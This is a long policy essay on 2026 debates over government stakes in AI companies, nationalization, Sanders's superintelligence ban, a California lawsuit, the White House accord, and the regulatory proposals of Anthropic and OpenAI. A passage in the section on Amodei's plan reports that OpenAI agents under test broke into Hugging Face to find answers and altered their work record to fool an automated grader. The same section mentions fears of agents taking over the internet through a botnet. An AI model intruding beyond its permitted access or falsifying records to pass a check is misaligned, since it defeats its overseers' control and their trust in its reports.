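Trump cited the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel as his example of a good deal. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million new Intel shares at $20.47 each, which gave it 9.9 percent of the company for about $8.9 billion, according to I-Connect007's *Intel, Trump Administration Reach Historic Agreement*. Two weeks earlier, Trump had called on Intel's chief executive to resign over his business ties to China. The shares cost taxpayers little extra because the administration paid with grants it had already promised the company, according to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026).

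The government got no seat on Intel's board and no right to inside information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most questions. BetaNews reports that the government can buy another 5 percent of Intel if the company's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51 percent. In return for the shares, the government also gave up conditions on earlier grants that would have let it reclaim money or share in profits.

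The Intel stake rose sharply in value and was worth more than $50 billion by May 2026, when Trump said he "should have asked for more", Malay Mail (2026) reported. By contrast, the government lost roughly $10 billion on the General Motors shares it took during the financial crisis, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). OPB also reports that some analysts wondered whether companies would order more Intel chips to please the president. If they did, even a stake without voting rights could distort the market.

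### Trump's remark and OpenAI's offer

On June 4, 2026, the news site NOTUS reported that senior officials had held early talks with AI companies about the government buying some of their shares. When reporters asked Trump about the idea the next day, he called it "almost" a partnership with the American public and said "We'll look into that", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says his team will ‘look into’ US taking stake*. He also said he had already spoken to the companies. This surprised some of the leading firms, four people told the Washington Examiner in *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026).

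OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested to the administration in early 2025 that the government take stakes in the major AI firms, according to an anonymous source quoted in *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies* (Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary). On July 2, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5 percent of the company. That share was worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation (Avcioglu 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*).

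OpenAI reportedly proposed that it and other leading developers each give up a 5 percent stake to a public fund. The fund would be modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Altman had discussed the plan with Trump, Lutnick, Bessent and Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, say reports*, though Reuters could not verify the Financial Times account. According to Mint's *Trump administration and Anthropic did not have talks about government taking stakes*, the talks were at an early stage and a deal would probably need approval from Congress.

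The offer could make commercial sense. Suppose OpenAI's owners feared a government action that would halve the company's value. Giving up 5 percent would break even if it made that action about ten percentage points less likely. OpenAI would not fall behind its rivals, since they would give up the same share. The research firm Forrester, quoted in Business Standard, forecasts that a stake could calm investors' worries about American regulation before OpenAI goes public, but could also lead other countries to demand stakes of their own. Kalash thinks a limited public stake could give AI companies political cover, because they could argue that citizens share in the profits.

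Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), by Mike Masnick, describes the same deal as "Donald Trump demanding a cut to avoid attacking these companies". The timing only partly supports that reading. The report appeared a week after OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but Altman had first raised the idea more than a year before. Either way, $42.6 billion is about 14,000 times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2025. A company confident that its lobbyists and donors would protect it would have had little reason to offer so much.

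It is less clear whether officials approached Anthropic. Adam Thierer's June essay for the R Street Institute cites press reports that officials had held preliminary discussions with companies including Anthropic. On July 2 a single unnamed source told Reuters that the administration and Anthropic had never discussed a stake, according to CNA's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*. Both accounts could be true if the June talks concerned some other way of sharing profits. Anthropic has suggested a "digital dividend", paid to Americans out of taxes on the AI sector. Unlike stakes, which a president could negotiate one company at a time, a tax would apply to every company under the same law.

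Trump gave his clearest answer in an interview with TIME on September 28, the day after he had dinner with Dario Amodei. He said he would not nationalize the labs. When the interviewers asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He also said that regulation could put AI companies out of business, according to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

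### What ownership would let the state do

The word "stake" covers arrangements that would give the government very different powers.

| Arrangement | Example | What the state could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive minority stake | Intel, 9.9 percent | Collect dividends and sell the shares | Choose directors or stop a model's release |
| Golden share | US Steel | Veto the decisions listed in the agreement | Make the company start something new |
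| Half the shares, with votes and board seats | Sanders's proposal for AI companies | Block major decisions, and win votes with one ally | Outvote all the other shareholders alone |
| Full ownership | The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company | Appoint managers, set research goals and choose customers | Stop staff from leaving |

A golden share carries veto rights regardless of its size. Trump obtained one in 2025 when he let Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel. According to Thierer, the administration has used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A golden share in a frontier developer could include a veto over new releases. The government could then do by contract what it did to Anthropic in June under export law, without a court having to decide whether export law gives it that power.

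Only full ownership or a controlling majority would let the government settle a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because it could then change the company's terms itself. As a passive shareholder, it could not have removed Anthropic's ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. A golden share would not have helped either, because a veto only stops a company from acting, and the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit something.

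Even a passive stake would change the government's incentives as a regulator. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which gives the government a reason to help the company grow. If the government owned 5 percent of OpenAI at its March valuation, a safety order that cut the company's value by 10 percent would cost the public fund about $4.3 billion. That loss is small beside the federal budget, but voters might notice a smaller dividend. In 2016, Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, cut his state's dividend roughly in half, and the cut contributed to the unpopularity that led him to abandon his re-election campaign in 2018. A dividend could therefore protect AI companies from regulation better than donations do.

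### The case for public ownership

In June Sanders proposed that the largest AI companies pay a one-time 50 percent tax in shares, which a public fund would hold. The government would get votes, board seats and the power to block decisions it thought bad for citizens. Sanders justified this by pointing out that companies had trained AI on humanity's books, art, journalism and computer code. The magazine Reason replied that all inventors build on earlier work, and that "influence does not create ownership". It is also hard to justify payment to the state on Sanders's grounds, because if the companies owe a debt for using people's work, they owe it first to the people who made that work.

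Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that if executives are right to forecast that AI will destroy the livelihoods of much of the population, they can hardly call partial nationalization unfair. This is a good argument for sharing the money AI makes, but a tax could do that without giving officials a say in how the companies run.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman bases his case for nationalization more on danger than on money. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. It cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Outsiders cannot see into the labs, so they cannot tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors. Ackerman argues that the companies should not control the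 technology in either case, because they would be either reckless or fraudulent.

Many people read the column as a call for a bailout, partly because France had paid owners heavily for the firms it nationalized in the 1980s. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman answered that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. Both ideas are legally difficult because owners have a constitutional right to compensation and the act's original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. The remaining parts of the act do not let the president take over a company.

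A deeper problem with nationalization is who would run the companies. Ackerman objects that AI is becoming embedded in the security state, but nationalization would hand the companies to the same government that had tried to force Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance. Public ownership makes AI accountable only if Congress, courts and elections can control the officials in charge. His argument is therefore stronger for a public body with its own legal duties than for a takeover by the president.

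Some socialists also oppose nationalization. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that companies designed AI to cheapen labor and concentrate power, and that public ownership would not change that.

### The case against it

Thierer's essay groups every form of state ownership together, from small stakes to full nationalization, and makes four main objections. Private firms discover what works by competing, and some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago. Once officials pick which firms to support, companies will compete for their favor. A state-run industry would lose the private initiative that put America ahead of its rivals. Finally, a government that owned AI models could control their output, which matters more as people come to rely on them for information.

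The objection about speech is the strongest, because the government has already tried to influence what models say. Trump's 2025 order on federal purchasing favors models that officials consider "ideologically neutral", and a government that owned the labs could apply such a test to the models everyone uses without writing a rule. Thierer's point about favoritism is a weaker argument against ownership in particular. His main example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which protected established airlines until the Carter administration worked with Congress to dismantle it. The board regulated airlines but did not own them, so the example counts equally against a badly designed licensing agency. His better evidence is the government's golden share in US Steel, which officials used to keep open a plant that the company wanted to close.

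The argument about competition also depends on the size of the stake. Intel kept its own managers, so it is hard to see how a 9.9 percent holding would have stopped it from experimenting. Thierer would reply that small holdings grow, and he points out that the administration had obtained shares or special rights in a dozen companies within a year. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations.

David Sacks, who had run AI policy in the White House until March, took Thierer's side. He attacked government equity on social media and called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax", according to Ma (2026) in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. That same week, Trump spoke favorably of public stakes. The industry could not unite against them because its best-known company had suggested the idea, while its closest ally in Washington opposed it.

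### The proposed ban

On September 23, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled a bill that would leave the companies in private hands but forbid much of what they do. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution.

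The bill defines superintelligence in two ways. One is AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the government. The other is AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second definition is so wide that a prosecutor could argue it bans existing products, since models on sale in 2026 already outperform most people at many kinds of mental work. The first targets the danger more precisely, but someone would have to show that a model had that ability before the model used it.

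Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The article described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules. The day before the unveiling, Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

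The sponsors wanted the ban to be a priority if Democrats won Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), but Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Sanders and Casar will also have to reintroduce the bill, because unfinished bills die when a Congress ends. Because the president opposes the ban so firmly, its failure so far is poor evidence of the companies' influence. Trump could also veto Sanders's separate bill for a wealth fund, which Republicans showed little enthusiasm for either. But he has shown interest in a smaller version of that idea, so a negotiated government stake is more likely than a ban.

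### The lawsuit

On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger AI poses to humanity.

California's main law of this kind bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and a judge can order a company to stop them. Private plaintiffs must first show that the practice cost them money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that an organization can qualify if it has spent its own resources responding to the practice, so the nonprofits may meet this first requirement.

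The plaintiffs are unlikely to win a complete halt. A judge would have to decide that building frontier models is unfair in itself, even though California's legislature chose in SB 53 to let developers continue if they publish their safety plans. A narrower order, perhaps about misleading claims of safety, is more plausible. If the case survives the first motions, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents about risk. The suit also avoids the companies' main strengths, lobbying and donations. But it could discourage executives from warning about risks if their warnings become evidence against them.

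### How economic weight protects the companies

AI companies also have power that comes from the size of their finances rather than from lobbying. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, some of it unrelated to AI, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. Anthropic has reportedly promised to spend at least $518 billion on computing over the next decade, about 80 percent of which it cannot cancel, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams. According to the same article, the company plans to raise more than $100 billion by selling shares to the public at a valuation near $2 trillion.

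The article argues that these share sales will make AI much harder to slow down. Pension funds and index funds would own the shares, so tens of millions of households would lose money if the government ordered a pause. A 10 percent fall in a $2 trillion company would destroy $200 billion of savings. The Securities and Exchange Commission can delay a share sale but cannot forbid one on the grounds that the business is dangerous. The article therefore asks Congress to require a federal license before any frontier developer sells shares to the public.

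An official may hold back from restricting AI companies for fear of a market crash, without having been lobbied. As with Newsom's worry about California's economy, this would not count as regulatory capture. The companies can still exploit the fear, and some of their spending on computers may partly serve that purpose, though they also need the computers.

Anthropic's economic weight did not protect it in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order deprived it of the use of its two best models for 18 days. The company was already worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a small group of investors and employees owned its shares, and the public could not watch the price fall. A similar order after a public offering would be a much better test of the theory that economic weight protects AI companies.

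### How it could bring the state in

The commitments that make a pause expensive also make a fall in revenue dangerous. Anthropic's non-cancellable spending comes to about $41 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years. Its revenue was running at close to $47 billion a year in May, according to Fortune. Revenue had grown 47-fold since early 2025, so it may easily outgrow the committed spending, but the company would have little room to cut costs if growth stopped. Fortune described a government stake in AI companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year as "a bailout in a blazer".

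In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that a public owner could align the models with democratic values instead of corporate profits. Buying after a crash would be cheaper and would meet less resistance, because owners with nearly worthless shares have little to defend.

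On October 29 progressives in the House introduced a resolution declaring that the government should not bail out AI companies if the boom collapses, according to HR NEWS (2026), which notes that nobody had yet proposed a bailout. The resolution cannot bind a later Congress. In September 2008 the House rejected a bank rescue, then passed a revised version four days later, after the stock market plunged. The resolution could have some effect before any collapse if it persuades lenders that the government will not repay them, because they would then charge AI companies more for risky loans.

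A crash would not necessarily force the government to act. WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002 was the largest in American history at the time, but the telephone company's network kept running while a court reorganized its debts. Data centers and trained models would survive a bankruptcy too, and Google or Microsoft could buy them. The government would be more likely to step in if the losses threatened the banks, or if the military depended on a lab that was about to close.

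### Two earlier tests

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had the kind of political power that the stabilizer argument describes. They were shareholder-owned companies, chartered by Congress, that bought home loans from banks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash, reported that the two companies spent $164 million on lobbying from 1999 to 2008. Their employees and political committees gave another $15 million to federal campaigns. In 2005 a Senate committee approved a bill to give them a tougher regulator. Freddie Mac secretly paid a consulting firm $2 million to turn Republican senators against the bill, and the full Senate never voted on it.

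The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that by the end of 2007, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had one dollar of capital for every $75 of mortgages they owned or guaranteed. House prices fell and the losses overwhelmed them. In September 2008 their regulator took control of both companies, replaced their chief executives and ordered them to stop lobbying. The Treasury got the right to buy 79.9 percent of their ordinary shares for almost nothing. Both companies were still under government control in 2025.

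Lobbying had helped protect Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from regulation, and the lack of regulation made a takeover more likely. The same could happen in AI if developers defeat a safety rule that would have prevented a disaster. The comparison has limits. Investors had long assumed that the government would back the two companies' debts, but they make no such firm assumption about OpenAI's. Banks under different rules also failed in 2008, so a tougher regulator might not have saved Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

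The steel companies kept their independence by winning in court. On April 8, 1952, with a strike hours away and American troops fighting in Korea, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to seize them. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize businesses to settle labor disputes and had refused. The Defense Production Act then included a procedure for requisitioning property, but the government had not used it because it thought it would be too slow.

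The steel companies' influence may have helped them in Congress. Truman twice invited Congress to approve or replace the seizure, and it did neither, which left him without the authority he needed. The industry had also campaigned against him in newspaper advertisements. But the companies won because no law authorized the seizure, and a steelmaker without political influence could have won on the same grounds.

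A frontier developer would have a similarly strong case if Trump seized it outright, since the requisition power that Truman left unused no longer exists. The steel ruling would help much less against an order like the one Anthropic received in June, because the Commerce Department relied on a statute. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's shareholders faced the same obstacle when they sued for years over the government's decision to take nearly all the companies' profits. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the 2008 law had given the regulator that power.

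Industry influence in Congress is therefore most useful against a takeover when it stops Congress from passing such a law. That protection can disappear quickly in a crisis. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked for emergency powers over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on July 13, 2008, and President George W. Bush signed them into law 17 days later.

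## September to December 2026: the leading developers ask for limits

In the fall of 2026, the heads of the two leading developers asked for limits on their own work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went as far as asking Congress for a law that would let the government stop a company from training a model. The argument that industry power keeps AI lightly regulated assumes that developers oppose strict rules like this one.

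### Amodei's plan to slow down

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. Its AI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they expected to find some of the answers there. They then altered the record of their work to fool the automated grader, according to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* in The American Conservative. On September 8 researcher Jacob Coxon announced in a post that he had left Anthropic because the industry was "gambling with our lives". The post drew 165 million views, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

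Four days later, Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to help build its own successors, which he thought had sped up progress drastically since the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents like OpenAI's could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wanted slower progress rather than a halt, and proposed three steps:

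- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier developer with the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei asked for the government's help.
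- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. For China he listed four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

Within two days Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, had endorsed the plan. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

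David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" without the government. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that their companies were so far ahead that they could slow frontier AI development by themselves. He wrote that making regulation a condition would show that they wanted regulatory capture, or that the whole campaign was an "election-season psyop".

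Altman partly agreed with Sacks. He welcomed a federal framework but said developers should not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He thought developers most clearly needed the government's help with international agreements.

### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump signed a one-page accord with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control, which each company promised to set up:

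1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and any unintended hacking.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

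The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". According to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Outside auditors and board committees make it somewhat firmer than the White House commitments of 2023, but the companies still choose their own auditors. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended the meeting but did not sign.

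Trump said that day that he would name someone within days to oversee the accord, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). On October 4 he named Jay Clayton, Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). All four are government officials. The force coordinates federal policy and must give the president a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The White House had not publicly named the committee's members by early December.

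The force took on part of the overseer's job. At a December 3 meeting, its members and the six companies agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each "will aim" to have its board committee meet by January 31, 2027. Missing these dates breaks no law, but Ferguson also chairs the Federal Trade Commission and could try to argue that a broken public promise about safety deceived consumers.

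### What each proposal asks of government

Anthropic was also circulating a bill in Congress. Politico obtained the draft in October, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes its terms. Developers would have to test their models and hire evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. If an evaluator found an imminent danger, the department could ask a federal judge to halt the model. The danger would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. No other agency could halt a model. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

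On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with five principles for a federal law. Hours later Altman and Brockman published a proposal that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They would measure progress mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

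| Proposal | What the government would do | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 12 | Require embedded evaluators, help developers coordinate, negotiate abroad | A general call for rules that keep abilities in balance with safety |
| White House accord, September 29 | Nothing required | None |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Register evaluators, collect safety reports | A judge could halt release or internal use at the Commerce Department's request |
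| Amodei, November 30 | Test models or license others to do so, require risk assessments and embedded evaluators, impose a waiting period, link the pace of progress to safety | The government could block training, internal use or release |
| Altman and Brockman, November 30 | No specific role | None, because developers would set the limits among themselves |

The waiting period in Amodei's second essay would last 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. He also asked for a ban on sending chips and chipmaking equipment to China and for floor preemption, a federal minimum that states could exceed, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

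Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to one that broke it, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who first proposed perplexity as the measure, acknowledged that it is hard to compare between labs and misses some improvements that come after basic training.

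### What the companies did without a law

Anthropic has given evaluators access to its offices and begun assessing the risks of training and using models internally. It postponed the basic training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and plans to move more than 100 others. It also plans to try a 14-day waiting period, though Amodei wants the law to require one four to six times as long.

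OpenAI committed to accepting independent evaluators too. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and began publishing its perplexity scores, which competitors could use. It also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that staff could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

Both companies kept selling more capable models throughout the fall, as The Washington Post noted in a report cited by The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. This does not contradict their promises, because Amodei and Altman had said that pacing would not mean stopping. But the continued sales make it hard to measure how much the companies gave up by restraining themselves, because outsiders do not know how fast they would otherwise have moved.

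### Sincere concern

If Amodei and Altman are sincerely worried, they should have held similar views before it was convenient, and they should make real sacrifices and support strong bills as well as weak ones.

Anthropic has been more consistent than OpenAI in supporting regulation. Amodei recommended a testing and auditing regime to a Senate committee in 2023. His company supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and in June 2026 he called for models to undergo technical testing, as aircraft do. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and proposed in 2025 that any federal requirements be voluntary (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, 2025). But OpenAI may have had good reason to change its mind, because its own model caused the Hugging Face break-in.

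In July 2026, before either chief executive's proposal, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international agreements, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Such employees usually own shares or options, so a slowdown could cost them money.

A theoretical paper on two competitors in an AI race, described in The New Indian Express, offers an answer to Sacks's question of why a worried developer would need a law. In one scenario, both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will keep going. They need only a way to check on each other, which embedded evaluators could provide. In another, the prize for winning is so large that each would race whatever the other did, and only a penalty would stop them. A sincere developer could therefore want evaluators, a law or both. OpenAI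 had reason to worry about being exploited, because it paused in September without knowing whether its rivals were following comparable standards.

The draft bill is the weakest part of Anthropic's record. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agreed that the draft gave the government less power than the House bill to write rules and shut down models, but he called it "pretty reasonable" and thought it gave auditors better access to information. The Hugging Face break-in did little damage, so it might not have met the draft's threshold for halting a model.

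Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had taken the thresholds from California law and was still working out how to turn Amodei's newer ideas into legislation. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* includes his response. Amodei's second essay partly supports him, since Amodei asked there for floor preemption and a power to block training. An essay is less of a commitment than a bill, though, so Anthropic's next draft will be better evidence of the limits it is prepared to accept.

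The draft's limits on the government may also reflect what happened to Anthropic in June, when the Commerce Department used a letter to make it withdraw two models. Requiring a judge's order would make that harder. Bullock said someone who cared about safety might still want to limit the government's powers if they did not trust the president to use them fairly. But Cimino said the draft would leave export controls in place, and those were the powers the department had used.

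### Entry-barrier capture

Since October 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his August 2026 remark that a federal testing body would work like a "DMV for AI", with models waiting in line as drivers do at a motor vehicle office.

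His economic argument is that an audit costs roughly the same however much the developer sells, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Anthropic has reportedly hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. That is about 0.4 percent of the $47 billion a year that Anthropic was earning in May. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 40 percent of it on the same contract. Even if it needed only a tenth as much auditing, it would spend 4 percent, about nine times Anthropic's share.

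Anthropic's proposed rules would exempt most small companies, though. They cover developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Townhall's September column argues that if Congress ties approval to model size, Anthropic would clear the threshold and start-ups would not. Under Anthropic's rules, start-ups below the threshold would benefit because they would have nothing to comply with. The burden would fall on a challenger that grew just large enough to be covered. If Anthropic later lobbied to lower the thresholds, Sacks's charge would become much more plausible.

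A slowdown's effect on the leading developer depends on how the slowdown is designed. Suppose a developer leads its rivals by four months. If it alone had to wait 90 days before using a new model for research, it could lose up to three months of that lead. If every developer had to wait equally, it would keep its lead, which is what Sacks means by a cartel. Under OpenAI's limits, the leader would reach each limit first and have to stop while others caught up. A company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to choose that rule unless it expected to pass the safety test sooner than its rivals.

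Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI in 2025 and joined OpenAI the next year, said in 2025 that technology firms have seldom lobbied for barriers to entry. If he is right, a request for regulation is not enough evidence that Anthropic is doing so. But this history is weaker evidence about a company that has asked for an approval system like the one for aircraft, because technology firms have seldom asked for that either. Other industries have benefited from such systems, and the Townhall column cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years.

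Sacks accused the companies of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability. Liability costs a large company more as its products cause more harm, so escaping it would be valuable. But Amodei's second essay proposes that developers remain liable even when they comply with the new rules.

The critics' doubts about the evaluators' independence are harder to dismiss. The American Conservative reports that METR, the nonprofit Amodei suggested as an evaluator, gets part of its money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. A friendly evaluator would make the rules easier on Anthropic but not necessarily harder on its rivals, so the concern is closer to weak-rule capture.

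The October draft also fits weak-rule capture better than entry-barrier capture. It would have replaced state rules with a federal standard that let the government halt a model only in extreme cases. Brennan and colleagues warned of this kind of capture in 2025, citing Washington state's facial recognition law. That law passed with Microsoft's support and made audits optional while activists were calling for bans on police use. Neither kind of capture has yet happened federally, because Congress has not passed such a law.

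### Goodwill before share sales and elections

Amodei published his first essay about seven weeks before the midterm elections, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company asking for a slowdown was leading the race, and argued that the industry should not be left to police itself. A reputation for caution could reassure investors and voters worried about the summer's incidents.

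The campaign probably had other motives too, because Amodei asked for stronger government powers on November 30, after the shares had been sold and the votes counted. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) puts Anthropic's value when it went public at about $1.5 trillion. Its shares rose 5 percent that Monday, according to a CNBC report cited in the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). It is hard to tell from one day's price why the shares moved, but investors evidently did not panic at the prospect of a law that could block Anthropic's products.

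The timing doesn't rule out that Anthropic was seeking goodwill, which it still needed from the Democrats who would run Congress from January. But delaying a model for six weeks is a lot to give up for goodwill. That explanation fits OpenAI's November proposal better, because Altman and Brockman asked for no law and the limits they described would bind nobody until rivals agreed. OpenAI did report a "real competitive cost" from its September pause, but only OpenAI knows how large it was.

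### Where the industry divides

Anthropic wants a law and OpenAI wants an agreement among developers, but both accept common limits. Many venture investors reject such limits. They profit when new companies can challenge established ones, and they fear that the federal government will choose which companies succeed. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) recounts Marc Andreessen's claim that Biden's officials told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies" and discouraged him from funding start-ups. His account is one-sided, and his firm owns shares in OpenAI, so it could gain if OpenAI were one of those companies.

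Chip makers disagree with Anthropic for different reasons. Amodei's plan would cut off chip sales to China, which Nvidia spent 2025 persuading Trump to reopen, and end Chinese customers' remote access to data centers. Slower AI development could also reduce demand for new chips. Nvidia gave up much less by signing the accord, because it did not mention exports.

Anyone can download an open model, so its developer, unlike the developer of a closed model, cannot recall it after release. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous open model would have to act before then. Requiring approval before release would therefore weigh most heavily on companies such as Meta. The accord contains no approval step, which may be why Meta could sign it. Meta had also become less willing to fight regulation through elections. It withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterms, according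 to a journalist quoted by thezvi.

### Whether a divided industry can block a law

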